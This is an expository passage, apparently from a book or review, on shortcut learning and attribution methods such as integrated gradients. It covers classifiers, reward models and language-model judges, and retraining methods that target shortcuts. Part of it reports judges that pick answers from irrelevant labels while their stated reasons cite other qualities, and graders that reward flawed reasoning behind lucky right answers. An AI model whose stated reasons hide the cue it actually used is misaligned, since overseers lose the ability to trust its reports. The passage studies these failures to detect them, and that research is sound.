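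One way to make such inputs familiar to the model is to train it on texts with words removed. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends this, and reports that the model's accuracy then falls much less when researchers remove words. Carton and colleagues point out that this training can introduce the opposite error, because a model trained on texts with only the relevant words may learn to infer the label from which words remain. On E-SNLI, accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent after such training, probably because of this leakage. Carton and colleagues suggest that the true value of the visible words lies between the results with and without the training. The extra training also produces a different model, so results from it aren't evidence about a classifier that a school already uses.

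Masking a word doesn't always hide the information it carries. Jiang and colleagues found that a model could sometimes infer a masked "not" from the grammar around it. In "She did ___ go", for example, the missing word is probably a negation. RORA therefore fills the gaps with words.

Replacing words with natural text avoids much of the problem. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compares four ways of changing the words that an attribution method ranks highest. Deleting the words, masking them or blocking the model's attention to them often gave results unlike the data that an instruction-tuned Gemma model normally handles, but the text stayed within the normal range when another language model rewrote them. However, a fluent rewrite can also change things the researcher didn't mean to change, such as the length or tone of an explanation.

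Tests can also use texts that already exist. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that random insertions and unrestricted rewrites tend to produce inputs unlike natural data, so it uses real dataset examples that differ from the original in only a few features. Such examples are easy to identify in tables, where one can count the differing columns, but harder to find among student explanations, which rarely differ from each other in just one respect.

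The objection applies to integrated gradients too, since most points on its path correspond to no real text. A person can at least read an edited response and judge whether a student might have written it. Control edits also help. The low-attribution phrases in the picture experiment showed how much damage came from unfamiliar wording alone. Researchers can use the same kind of control when editing inputs to the reward models and judges that grade language-model output.

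Of the four versions of the student response, the objection applies most to the one that pairs a wrong answer with a sound explanation. That combination is unusual, and it has no class of its own in Imran and Bulathwela's data. Students often write −3 with a sound explanation, some write it with a flawed one, and wrong answers with flawed explanations are also common. The interaction is the least reliable measurement because it depends on the unusual version.

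Measuring the explanation effect requires only the two versions with the right answer. A researcher could take each flawed response to (−8) − (−5) in the test set and replace its explanation with a classmate's explanation for the same question that the raters judged sound. Every word the classifier saw would still come from a real student. Matching the two explanations for length would remove one obvious difference between them.

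## Verifiers, reward models and judges trained on outcome labels

The people who labelled the Eedi responses read each explanation, so flawed reasoning had its own label. Developers who train models to grade solutions written by language models often lack such labels. They have many solutions and an easy way to check the final answer.

A reward model scores another model's output. It is also called a verifier when the score represents correctness, and a judge when it is a language model that writes out a verdict. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several solutions, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that score highly.

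### Outcome labels and lucky answers

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of training such a grader, using models fine-tuned from GPT-4. For the outcome-supervised grader, they sampled 100 solutions to each problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and usually checked the final answers automatically. The outcome label is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong, and the loss is again cross-entropy. The grader estimates the probability that the solution is correct after every token, and its estimate at the last token is the score for the whole solution.

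An outcome label doesn't depend on the reasoning. A solution that subtracts 5 from 8, adds a minus sign and arrives at −3 gets the same label as a sound one, and Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that automatic checking misgrades such cases. If the Eedi data had such labels, spotting the flaws in the 61 flawed-reasoning cases would increase a grader's loss.

Even so, outcome labels don't necessarily produce a grader that ignores the reasoning. The Eedi classifier could memorize 15 correct options, but a grader has no answer key for a new problem, so it must work out the answer or infer from the steps whether the answer is likely to be right. In an invented set of 1,000 solutions, 300 are sound with right answers, 680 are flawed with wrong answers, and 20 are flawed with right answers. Predicting from the overall share of right answers alone gives a loss of 0.627. Predicting only from a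 perfect judgement of the reasoning lowers it to 0.091, a reduction of 86 per cent. Training therefore strongly rewards a grader that can't solve the problems for using the steps, but only as evidence about the answer. The steps can add less as the grader gets better at determining the answer directly.

### Step labels

For the process-supervised grader, human labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. After each step, the grader predicts the probability that the step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Probabilities of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90 give a score of about 0.09, so one low-rated step gives a solution a low score even if its final answer is right. The grader processes the solution from left to right, so it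 scores the early steps before it reaches the final answer.

Lightman and colleagues compared the graders by having each one choose the best of many solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained grader chose a solution with the right answer 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for the outcome-trained grader and 61.3 per cent for a majority vote.

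The two graders had different training data, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. Their large step-trained grader replaced the human labellers. Step labels gave the best results. Outcome labels from the large grader gave better results than labels from checking the final answer. The large grader could reject a right answer reached by bad reasoning, so this difference is fairly direct evidence that labelling such answers as correct harms training.

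None of these tests measures how well a grader detects flawed reasoning behind a right answer, because any chosen solution with the right answer counts as a success. Solutions with flawed reasoning but right answers are probably also scarce in PRM800K. Only 14.2 per cent of its solutions end in the right answer, because the researchers chose convincing solutions with wrong answers for the labellers to review.

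Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, describe outcome and process rewards as the two most common signals for training models to reason. For mathematics, the outcome reward can come from checking the answer, without a trained grader. Step labels now come in two forms that are easy to confuse. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the position of the first wrong step, much as PRM800K does, but notes that other researchers train graders to estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer.

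Developers can produce labels of the latter sort without human labellers. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the procedure. A language model continues the solution *K* times from step *t*, and the label is the share of continuations whose answer $a^{(k)}$ matches the right answer $a^*$:

$$\hat{y}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[a^{(k)} = a^*\big]$$

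A more lenient version gives the label 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. If continuations from a flawed step reach the right answer 5 per cent of the time, 16 attempts will give the step a "correct" label 56 per cent of the time. *SCAN* (2025) points out that such labels measure the continuing model's chance of reaching the answer, not whether the step is correct. The student's "8 minus 5 is 3" would probably get a high label, because a model continuing from there could easily add the minus sign and arrive at −3. These step labels still depend on the final answer, so they can reward flawed steps when the answer is right by luck.

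### Removing the question or the steps

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how a grader's scores change when parts of its input are missing. They sampled 32 solutions per question from four mathematics datasets, removed part of each input and measured the absolute change in the score. Removing all the steps and leaving only the boxed final answer changed the scores most. Removing the question generally changed them less. A grader that worked out the answer from the question and compared it with the solution's answer would show the opposite pattern, because it would need the question but its scores would hardly change without the steps. The results are plots for a single grader, a step-level reward model from Skywork with 1.5 billion parameters.

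The study gives exact numbers for a different test, in which four graders, given intact or edited inputs, each chose the best of several solutions. The table shows the percentage of chosen solutions with the right answer, averaged over MATH500, GSM8K, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. The Skywork graders chose from 16 solutions and the Llama graders from 8.

| Input to the grader | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama 8B, outcome-trained | Llama 8B, step-trained |
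|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grader | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of the steps removed | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Last half of the steps removed | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Question from another problem | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

(The last two averages for Skywork 7B differ from the printed ones by up to a point, because the printed ones don't match the four scores behind them.)

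The Skywork graders add only two or three points even with intact inputs, so the Llama graders are more informative. Removing the question hurt the outcome-trained Llama grader as much as removing the first half of the steps. The claim that the question matters less than the steps therefore holds for the changes in one grader's scores, but not for this grader's choices. Xu and colleagues do not report the graders' choices when all the steps are removed.

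The outcome-trained grader also raised accuracy when given only the first half of the solution, which would normally not include the final answer. Accuracy rose from 24.8 to 32.6 per cent, three quarters of the grader's full gain. A grader that only checked answers could not have done this, but one would expect it from a grader that uses the steps to predict whether the answer will be right.

Removing the question is also a mild edit, because a solution usually repeats most of what the question contained. Substituting another problem's question did much more damage and left both Llama graders worse than no grader. In the plots for the small Skywork model, changing the numbers in the question disturbed the scores even more, especially on GSM8K. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess consistency rather than whether the reasoning is right. But a good grader also checks that a solution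 uses the numbers in the question.

The dependence on steps shows that these scores don't come from the answer alone, but not that the graders judge whether the steps are valid. The score for a bare boxed answer could change because the grader can no longer check the argument, because it rewards a familiar layout, or because its training data had no such inputs. The absolute change also doesn't show whether the score rose or fell. A better test would replace one valid step with an invalid one of similar length, keep the final answer, and check whether the score drops. This would measure the explanation effect from the four versions of the student's response, but for a single step.

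### Depending on a cue without following it

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows that dependence on the reasoning can be misleading. It studies judges that read the log of an AI agent's failed run and name the step where it went wrong. One set of logs comes from ALFAgent, which carries out household tasks in a text game, such as finding a book and putting it on a sofa. The set has 311 runs of 30 steps, and the benchmark's designers injected one error into each run. The labels record where the error is, so they are far more specific than outcome labels.

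Xu and Gao fine-tuned each of two open models twice on these labels and tested them on runs from held-out tasks. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the judge identified the right step.

| Input | Qwen2.5-1.5B, before | Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned twice | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | 5.5 | 100.0, 99.7 | 51.4 | 99.7, 99.7 |
| All reasoning removed | 4.8 | 8.4, 8.4 | 9.6 | 8.7, 15.8 |
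| Reasoning added after the error | 6.1 | 2.3, 0.6 | 46.9 | 64.0, 68.8 |

GPT-4.1, prompted but not fine-tuned, scored 58.8 per cent on the original logs. The third row rules out the simple explanation of the first two, that the fine-tuned judges had learned to examine the agent's reasoning for mistakes. When the designers injected an error, the agent resumed without recording any more reasoning. Picking the last step with any reasoning therefore finds the error in 310 of the 311 runs (99.7 per cent), without any understanding of the text.

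To test whether the judges used this cue, Xu and Gao left the error in place and had another model write a plausible sentence of reasoning for every step after it. The fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points. The added text alone explains little of this drop, since Qwen3-8B lost only 4.5 points before fine-tuning and a simple word-based classifier that reads one step at a time lost 9. In a separate control on one fine-tuned version of each model, adding a generic sentence to every step before the error caused no loss, but adding it after the error lowered the two judges' scores by 59.2 and 1.3 points.

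One would expect a judge that had learned "pick the last step with reasoning" to name step 30 after the edit. To measure this, let *f* be the judge, *c*(*X*) the step that the cue points to in log *X*, and τ the edit that moves the cue. The follow rate is

$$\mathcal{F} = \Pr\big[f(\tau(X)) = c(\tau(X)) \;\big|\; f(X) = c(X),\ c(\tau(X)) \neq c(X)\big]$$

The rate at which answers followed the moved cue was at most 8.4 per cent for the fine-tuned judges. Their accuracy still collapsed when the cue moved, so the low rate alone would wrongly suggest that they didn't use the cue. Xu and Gao describe this as depending on a cue without following it. Every answer that became wrong was a step after the error, and for the smaller model most were step 29. The judges had learned something tied to where the original reasoning ended, but not the simple rule that a person would write down.

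The same distinction applies to a classifier that marks responses. It may depend on the answer in a response even if changing that answer doesn't change the verdict in the way the answer-checking rule predicts. Researchers should therefore also measure how much accuracy falls overall.

The larger judges still found the error in about two thirds of the edited logs, so they had learned more than where the reasoning stops. But they may not have compared the error with earlier steps. The word-based classifier, which never sees two steps together, found the error in all 311 original logs because the wording of the faulty step identifies it. The results come from one agent and one way of injecting errors, but they show that precise step labels don't prevent a shortcut when something else in the data marks the same step.

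### Right verdicts with wrong critiques

Many current judges write a critique of two responses before choosing the better one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now mainly train these judges by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for choosing the response that people preferred but not for the critique itself. This is outcome supervision of the judge, where the verdict corresponds to the final answer and the critique to the reasoning.

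Wang and colleagues measured how often judges gave a right verdict with a flawed critique on HelpSteer3, a dataset of paired responses with human critiques. The rate was 44.2 per cent for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained in this way, 33.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a similar check on mathematics problems, where the models wrote solutions instead of judging them, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare.

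They attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. Suppose that a model finds a sound reason in a share *s* of cases and otherwise guesses, with probability *g* of being right. The share of its right answers that have no sound reason behind them is

$$q = \frac{(1-s)\,g}{s + (1-s)\,g}$$

With two choices, *g* is 0.5, so Gemini's 26.1 per cent implies that *s* is about 0.59. If *g* were 0.01, as it might be for a problem with a numerical answer, the same *s* would give a *q* of only 0.7 per cent. The guessing model also predicts accuracies of 79 per cent for Gemini and 75 per cent for Claude. Their actual accuracies on HelpSteer3 are 82 and 80 per cent.

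The measured shares are probably somewhat too high. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each critique's soundness by comparing it with the human one, so a critique could count as flawed if it identified a real weakness that the human critique didn't mention. This method was correct on about 92 per cent of 49 hand-labelled critiques.

When a question has many possible answers, a random guess is unlikely to be right, but a systematic error can still give the correct answer. For (−8) − (−5), the student's faulty rule always gives −3, which is correct, so *g* is close to 1 for anyone who uses it. The low rate on mathematics problems therefore doesn't carry over to questions where a common misconception happens to give the correct answer.

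### Judges without task-specific fine-tuning

Prompted judges haven't learned a benchmark's cues from its labels, because they weren't trained on them. On the ALFAgent logs with added reasoning, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost only 4 and 9 points. But prompted judges can still use other shortcuts. When Imran and Bulathwela tested Gemini 3 Flash on PRM800K, it missed more errors in solutions with the right final answer than in those with a wrong one.

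In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached irrelevant labels to pairs of responses and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better response and give a reason. They used 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The table shows how often the judge chose the first response when that response had the favoured label and when the labels were swapped.

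| Judge and task | Labels | First response has the favoured label | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | written in 2025, written in 1950 | 72% | 42% |
| Gemini, answers | written in 2025, written in 1950 | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, answers | human expert, unknown source | 62% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, stories | human, language model | 78% | 62% |
| Gemini, stories | human, language model | 83% | 61% |

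Some other shifts were only 3 to 5 points, too small to interpret with 100 pairs. The larger shifts are hard to dismiss because the text of the responses never changed. In their stated reasons, the judges cited qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned a label, so someone who read only these reasons would not have discovered the cue.

GPT-4o also did worse when it had more of the reasoning to read. In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked it whether solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, were correct. It saw either the whole output, including the solver's long private reasoning, or only the part after that reasoning ended. (That part is labelled "Answer Only" in the paper, but it can include a written explanation as well as the answer.)

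| Solver and competition year | Accuracy, final part only | Accuracy, full output |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, 2024 | 58.6% | 47.5% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, 2025 | 59.2% | 47.1% |
| Polaris-4B, 2024 | 80.1% | 64.3% |
| Polaris-4B, 2025 | 73.0% | 59.3% |

Liang and colleagues scored the verdicts against the final answer, so a judge that rejected a lucky right answer would have been marked wrong. That can't explain the whole drop, because with the full output GPT-4o accepted fewer of the solutions with right answers and also rejected fewer of those with wrong ones. The long reasoning seems to have made it worse at both. Even GPT-4o's best result was only slightly better than calling every solution correct, since about 79 per cent of the Polaris solutions for 2024 had the right answer. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer judges may handle long reasoning better.

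### Gradient attributions on graders

No published study appears to apply integrated gradients to a verifier, reward model or judge of this kind to look for shortcuts. The closest work uses simpler gradient methods to divide a grader's reward among the tokens of a solution, so that reinforcement learning can encourage or discourage particular tokens.

Wu and colleagues estimate how much a step's reward *R* would change if a padding token replaced token *i*. With $e_i$ for the token's embedding and $e_\varnothing$ for the padding token's, the estimate is

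$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R \cdot (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

*Grad2Reward* (2026) applies gradient times input to a judge's verdict token. This method is integrated gradients with a padding baseline and a single step. Even with many steps, integrated gradients with that baseline often missed the tokens that Bastings and colleagues planted in BERT's training data.

Wu and colleagues report that their method raised one model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 28.8 to 40.3 per cent. The comparison model received only outcome rewards, while theirs also received the step rewards that the attributions divide up, so the gain isn't evidence that the attributions are faithful. They also found that using the signs of the attributions, which should separate helpful tokens from harmful ones, worked worse than using only their sizes.

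The fine-tuned ALFAgent judges would be a hard test for integrated gradients. They depend partly on the absence of reasoning after the error, and an empty field has no reasoning tokens to score. Integrated gradients might well assign the attribution to the last reasoning in the log, which is at the faulty step. A researcher would then see the faulty step highlighted and could easily conclude that the judge had based its verdict on the mistake itself.

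## Retraining against the shortcut

Retraining can test whether an attribution is correct. If integrated gradients (IG) has found the words behind a classifier's shortcut, a new classifier trained to rely less on those words should be more accurate on data where the shortcut fails. Its accuracy should stay about the same or fall a little on ordinary data, where the shortcut works.

Retraining changes more than the model's use of the words the attribution method flagged, so scores can improve even if the attribution was wrong. To rule this out, a researcher has to repeat the retraining with deliberately wrong words and compare the results, which few have done.

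### Softening the labels of suspicious examples

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, combined IG with word counts to estimate how strongly each training example invites a shortcut. For each word *w* and label *y*, they computed the local mutual information:

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,y) = p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

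It is high for words that are common and occur more often with one label than with the others, such as "not" with "contradiction". For each label, they treated the top 5 per cent of words as likely shortcuts. The rest of the method has five steps:

1. They train an ordinary classifier and save a copy after the first epoch (one pass through the training data).
2. They compute IG for the probability of each example's true label. If either of the two highest-scoring words is in the top 5 per cent, *u* is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
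3. They compare the example's attributions after the first epoch with those at the end of training. The cosine similarity between the two is *v*, or 0 if the predicted label changed. Models tend to learn shortcuts early, so attributions that settle early are a warning sign.
4. They add *u* and *v* and rescale the sum to lie between 0 and 1. This is the example's shortcut degree, *b*.
5. They train a new classifier on softened targets.

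If the original classifier gave label *j* the probability $p_j$, the softened target is

$$s_j = \frac{p_j^{\,1-b}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,1-b}}$$

For the student's response to (−8) − (−5), the probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006 become 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06 when *b* = 0.5, and all become one third when *b* = 1. The new classifier's loss gives 80 per cent of the weight to these targets and 20 per cent to the true label. Being confident on a suspicious example therefore reduces the loss by less, but the loss contains no information about which words the classifier should use instead.

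Du and colleagues computed integrated gradients (IG) only through the layers they had added on top of BERT. The scores therefore apply to BERT's output at each word's position, which already contains information from the rest of the text.

Du and colleagues found that the highest-scoring word was among the likely shortcuts in 25.3 per cent of the examples in MNLI, a large inference dataset. They take this as a sign that the classifier relies more on such words. But their list of likely shortcuts is the top 5 per cent of words, which includes many of the common words found in most sentences, so a word picked at random might be on the list just as often. They don't report how often that would happen.

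The list can also include genuine evidence. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz applied a version of the same test to eight classification datasets. In "This is awesome!", the test flagged both the exclamation mark and "awesome" as shortcuts for the "positive" label.

### Masking the highest-scoring tokens

In *DBR*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) mask suspected shortcut tokens, using a method called divergence-based regularisation. They train an ordinary BERT, compute IG for the true label, and treat the three highest-scoring tokens in each text as suspected shortcuts. A small network then predicts the label from those three tokens alone. They rescale the variance of its predicted probabilities to between 0 and 1 and use the result as the probability of masking the tokens, so masking is most frequent in texts whose label is easy to predict from the three tokens.

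The new classifier processes both the original text and this version, and training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(p_{\text{masked}},\, p_{\text{original}}\big)$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and JSD is the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance defined earlier. The classifier therefore incurs a penalty whenever masking changes its output. The weight λ is 1.5 or 3, depending on the dataset. RORA's invariance penalty has a similar purpose.

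The small network correctly classified 97.25 per cent of a sample of MNLI training examples, whereas BERT scores 84.5 per cent on new examples. Three words are unlikely to predict the label that accurately. The network's input was BERT's encoding of the three tokens, which probably carried information from the rest of the text and from labels that BERT had memorised. If so, the network's confidence is a poor measure of how well the words alone predict the label.

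Li and colleagues acknowledge that a high-scoring token may be genuine evidence, such as "excellent" in a film review, so they don't mask every text. A marking classifier would have the same problem if the method masked the answer, −3. The classifier could reduce the penalty by giving the same output with and without the answer, even though a good marker needs it.

### Accuracy on ordinary and shifted data

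Both methods used BERT on MNLI and on FEVER, where the task is to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Li and colleagues also used QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same. The hard subset of MNLI contains examples that a model can't easily classify from the second sentence alone. In the two symmetric test sets for FEVER, the cue words occur equally often with both labels. PAWS, the shifted set for QQP, pairs questions that share most of their words.

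| Test set | Du and colleagues, before | After | Li and colleagues, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary | 84.2% | 84.4% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| MNLI, hard | 75.4% | 77.1% | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| HANS | 52.2% | 58.0% | 62.4% | 68.6% |
| FEVER, ordinary | 85.1% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| FEVER, symmetric 1 | 54.0% | 57.9% | 55.1% | 59.2% |
| FEVER, symmetric 2 | 62.4% | 65.0% | 63.1% | 66.4% |
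| QQP, ordinary | | | 91.0% | 90.7% |
| PAWS | | | 33.5% | 41.8% |

Accuracy on the shifted sets rose by 1.7 to 8.3 points, with almost no loss on ordinary data. The largest gains are on HANS and PAWS, which test whether overlap between two sentences misleads a model. Neither method looks for overlap, so the retraining must have had some more general effect. The gains are therefore consistent with IG having found the right words, but don't prove it. HANS scores also depend heavily on the set-up, since the two unrepaired BERTs differ by 10 points, more than either method gained.

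A control by Du and colleagues helps to separate these effects. They shuffled the shortcut degrees among the training examples, which kept the amount of softening the same but applied it to the wrong examples. Accuracy on HANS still rose from 52.2 to 55.3 per cent, about half of the full method's gain. On the hard part of MNLI, accuracy fell from 75.4 to 73.7 per cent with the shuffled degrees but rose to 77.1 per cent with the correct ones. Choosing the right examples therefore mattered on the hard set, whereas much of the improvement on HANS came from softening in general.

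The control doesn't isolate the effect of integrated gradients (IG), because the shortcut degree also depends on the word counts. Testing two random words per example against the list, instead of the two that IG ranked highest, would have isolated it.

They also planted a shortcut by putting a double quotation mark before the second sentence in 10 per cent of the "entailment" training examples. They then added the mark to every example in the hard test set. An ordinary DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, labelled all of them "entailment". After the repair, it correctly classified 30 per cent of the contradictions and 18 per cent of the neutral pairs. The repair weakened a known shortcut, but the mark still misled the classifier most of the time. Disabling a few attention heads in GPT-2 required no retraining and removed a larger share of the damage from planted actors' names.

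### Gradients on answer tokens during training

A method from March 2026 seems to measure exactly what the span ratio measures, because it compares gradients on answer tokens with gradients on reasoning tokens. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, train a model to write out its reasoning followed by an answer. For each training example they compute

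$$R = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{answer}} \lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell_t \rVert}{\sum_{t \in \text{answer or reasoning}} \lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell_t \rVert}$$

where $\ell_t$ is the training loss on output token *t* and θ stands for the model's parameters.

IG differentiates a trained model's output with respect to its input text, whereas Cao and colleagues differentiate the training loss with respect to the parameters. Cao and colleagues' gradients therefore don't attribute anything to the input. Their answer tokens are text the model is learning to write, and *R* measures how much the answer contributes to the next change in the parameters. A high value could just mean that the model has learned to write the reasoning but still gets the answer wrong, since a token's gradient shrinks as its loss approaches zero. A marking classifier outputs only a label, so *R* is undefined for it.

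The method also uses *A*, the cosine similarity between the example's gradient and the gradient on a separate validation set. With the settings that Cao and colleagues chose, the shortcut score and the example's weight in training are

$$S = \max(0,\ 0.3 - A) + \max(0,\ R - 0.5), \qquad w = e^{-3S}$$

An example with *A* = 0 and *R* = 0.8 has a score of 0.6 and a weight of 0.17. The method also edits the gradients, halving the answer tokens' contribution when *R* is above 0.5 and removing the component along the validation gradient when *A* is below 0.3. As printed, the formula removes that component even when *A* is slightly positive and the update would have helped.

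Tests of the method used three artificial tasks and a model with 3.2 million parameters. In one task, the model must decide whether *a* + *b* is at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether *a* is at least 5. The shortcut determined the labels of 70 per cent of the training examples.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy where the shortcut is wrong | F1 for detecting shortcut examples |
|---|---|---|---|
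| Ordinary | 68.8% | 19.4% | |
| Weights only | 75.2% | 40.1% | 0.85 |
| Gradient editing only | 73.5% | 40.5% | 0.82 |
| Both | 92.5% | 87.9% | 0.64 |

The improvement is very large, but the version that was worst at identifying shortcut examples had by far the best accuracy. The validation set is another likely source of the gain. All 500 of its examples follow the true rule, while only about 600 of the 2,000 training examples do, so it would have been useful to compare the method with ordinary training on both sets together.

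### Choosing which reasoning to learn from

IG can also select material for a model to learn from. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, applied it to the long solutions that reasoning models write, which contain much repetition. They split each solution into segments at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and computed each token's attribution for the correct final answer. For a segment of *N* tokens with attributions $a_n$, they defined two measures:

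$$\text{strength} = \frac{\sum_n |a_n|}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{\left|\sum_n a_n\right|}{\sum_n |a_n|}$$

Two tokens with attributions of +0.90 and −0.85 have a strength of 1.24 and a consistency of 0.03. Four tokens with attributions of +0.20 each have a strength of 0.40 and a consistency of 1. Using both measures avoids having to choose between signed and absolute sums, a choice that can reverse a span ratio.

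They kept the strongest segments until these made up 70 per cent of the total strength, then discarded any with a consistency above 0.8. They think a segment whose tokens all push the same way is often shallow, for example because it only explains an answer already reached. During training the model still received the whole solution, but the loss counted only the tokens in the selected segments. The table shows the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks.

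| Segments in the loss | One deterministic output per question | Average over sampled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| A random third | 45.1% | 50.8% |
| Chosen with IG | 46.9% | 51.7% |

The comparison with random segments makes this a better test than most. Random segments gave almost no improvement, so the choice of segments seems to matter. But the advantage in the first column depends on four problems. The model trained on IG-chosen segments solved 12 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, and the model trained on everything solved 8. That difference adds 2.2 points to the six-benchmark average, slightly more than the whole gain. The sampled results are steadier, but there IG is only 0.9 points ahead of random selection. The chosen segments also tend to be long, so the random third probably contained less text. Wang and colleagues weren't trying to remove a shortcut, and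 none of the benchmarks was built to expose one.

### Attributions from one epoch to the next

If a classifier adopts a shortcut partway through training, a developer might notice and stop training. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) proposes computing token attributions for the same 500 examples after every epoch. The drift $D_t$ is 1 minus the rank correlation between an example's token attributions at epochs *t* − 1 and *t*, averaged over the examples. The stabilisation point is the first epoch at which the average of $D_t$ and $D_{t+1}$ is no higher than the median drift of the whole run.

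In experiments with two small models, two datasets and five epochs of training, this point fell at epoch 3 every time, with and without a planted shortcut. The rule itself can produce that result. Five epochs give four drift values, $D_2$ to $D_5$. If they fall steadily, their median is the average of $D_3$ and $D_4$, which is the quantity the rule checks at epoch 3. The agreement between runs is therefore not evidence that the models' reasoning settled at the same time.

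When Dhayalkar planted a token that matched the label in 80 per cent of the training examples, the token's share of the attribution peaked near epoch 3, while accuracy on clean data stayed high. Tracking that share could warn a developer who already suspects the token. But low drift means only that attributions have stopped changing, which also happens when a classifier has settled on a shortcut. Stopping at epoch 3 might have selected the version that relied most on the planted token. Dhayalkar did not test whether stopping there improves accuracy on shifted data.

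### Training on the words that people mark

Developers can also encourage a classifier to use the right words instead of penalising suspicious ones. People mark the words that justify each label (the rationale), and developers add a term to the loss that rewards agreement between the rationale and the classifier's attributions or attention. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) did this with the last-layer attention of four models, on 14 versions of six datasets.

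The average score improved in 6 of the 14 cases for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo, or 27 of 56 in all, which is what one would expect if the rationales made no difference on average. The method worked best when BERT detected arguments on topics absent from the training data, where F1 rose by 14 per cent, compared with 1 per cent on familiar topics. Pythia and GPT-Neo did not benefit on either kind of topic, and ModernBERT improved only slightly, and not reliably, on familiar ones. Kamp and colleagues also found that they could not predict the gains from whether the marked words alone were enough for a confident prediction.

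*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) examines what such training does to the model. The researchers trained classifiers on short film reviews and tested them on reviews from other sources, with 15 training runs per method. To check whether a classifier relied on the words people had marked, they used attribution methods that were not used in training, such as DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through all the layers. They scored agreement with the human marks on a scale where 50 is chance.

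| Training | F1, film reviews like the training data | F1, Yelp reviews | Agreement, last-layer attention | Agreement, DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.4 | 94.4 | 35.6 | 57.5 |
| Last-layer attention encouraged to match the marks | 94.3 | 95.1 | 78.6 | 57.8 |
| Attention across all layers forced to match the marks | 91.1 | 92.4 | 63.2 | 81.3 |

In the second row, the last-layer attention came to match the marks, but the DecompX attributions hardly changed. Training had apparently changed the classifier's attention without changing which words it relied on. Its score on Yelp reviews still rose slightly. In the third row, the classifier relied more on the marked words, and its scores fell on both kinds of review. The fall on Yelp is about six standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that greater reliance on the marked words doesn't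 seem to have caused the improvement on new kinds of data. They suggest that one benefit of the milder training is that fewer runs produce a model that generalises badly.

### Better scores from the wrong cues

The clearest demonstration of this confound comes from models that answer questions about pictures. These models often ignore the picture and give the most common answer to that type of question. To correct this, developers trained the models to be sensitive to the regions of the picture that people looked at, and accuracy rose on a test set where the common answers had changed. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions.

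| Training | Accuracy where common answers have changed |
|---|---|
| No correction | 40.1% |
| Regions that people found important | 48.2% |
| Regions that people found unimportant | 48.0% |
| Random regions | 48.1% |
| No regions, only a penalty on every answer | 48.9% |

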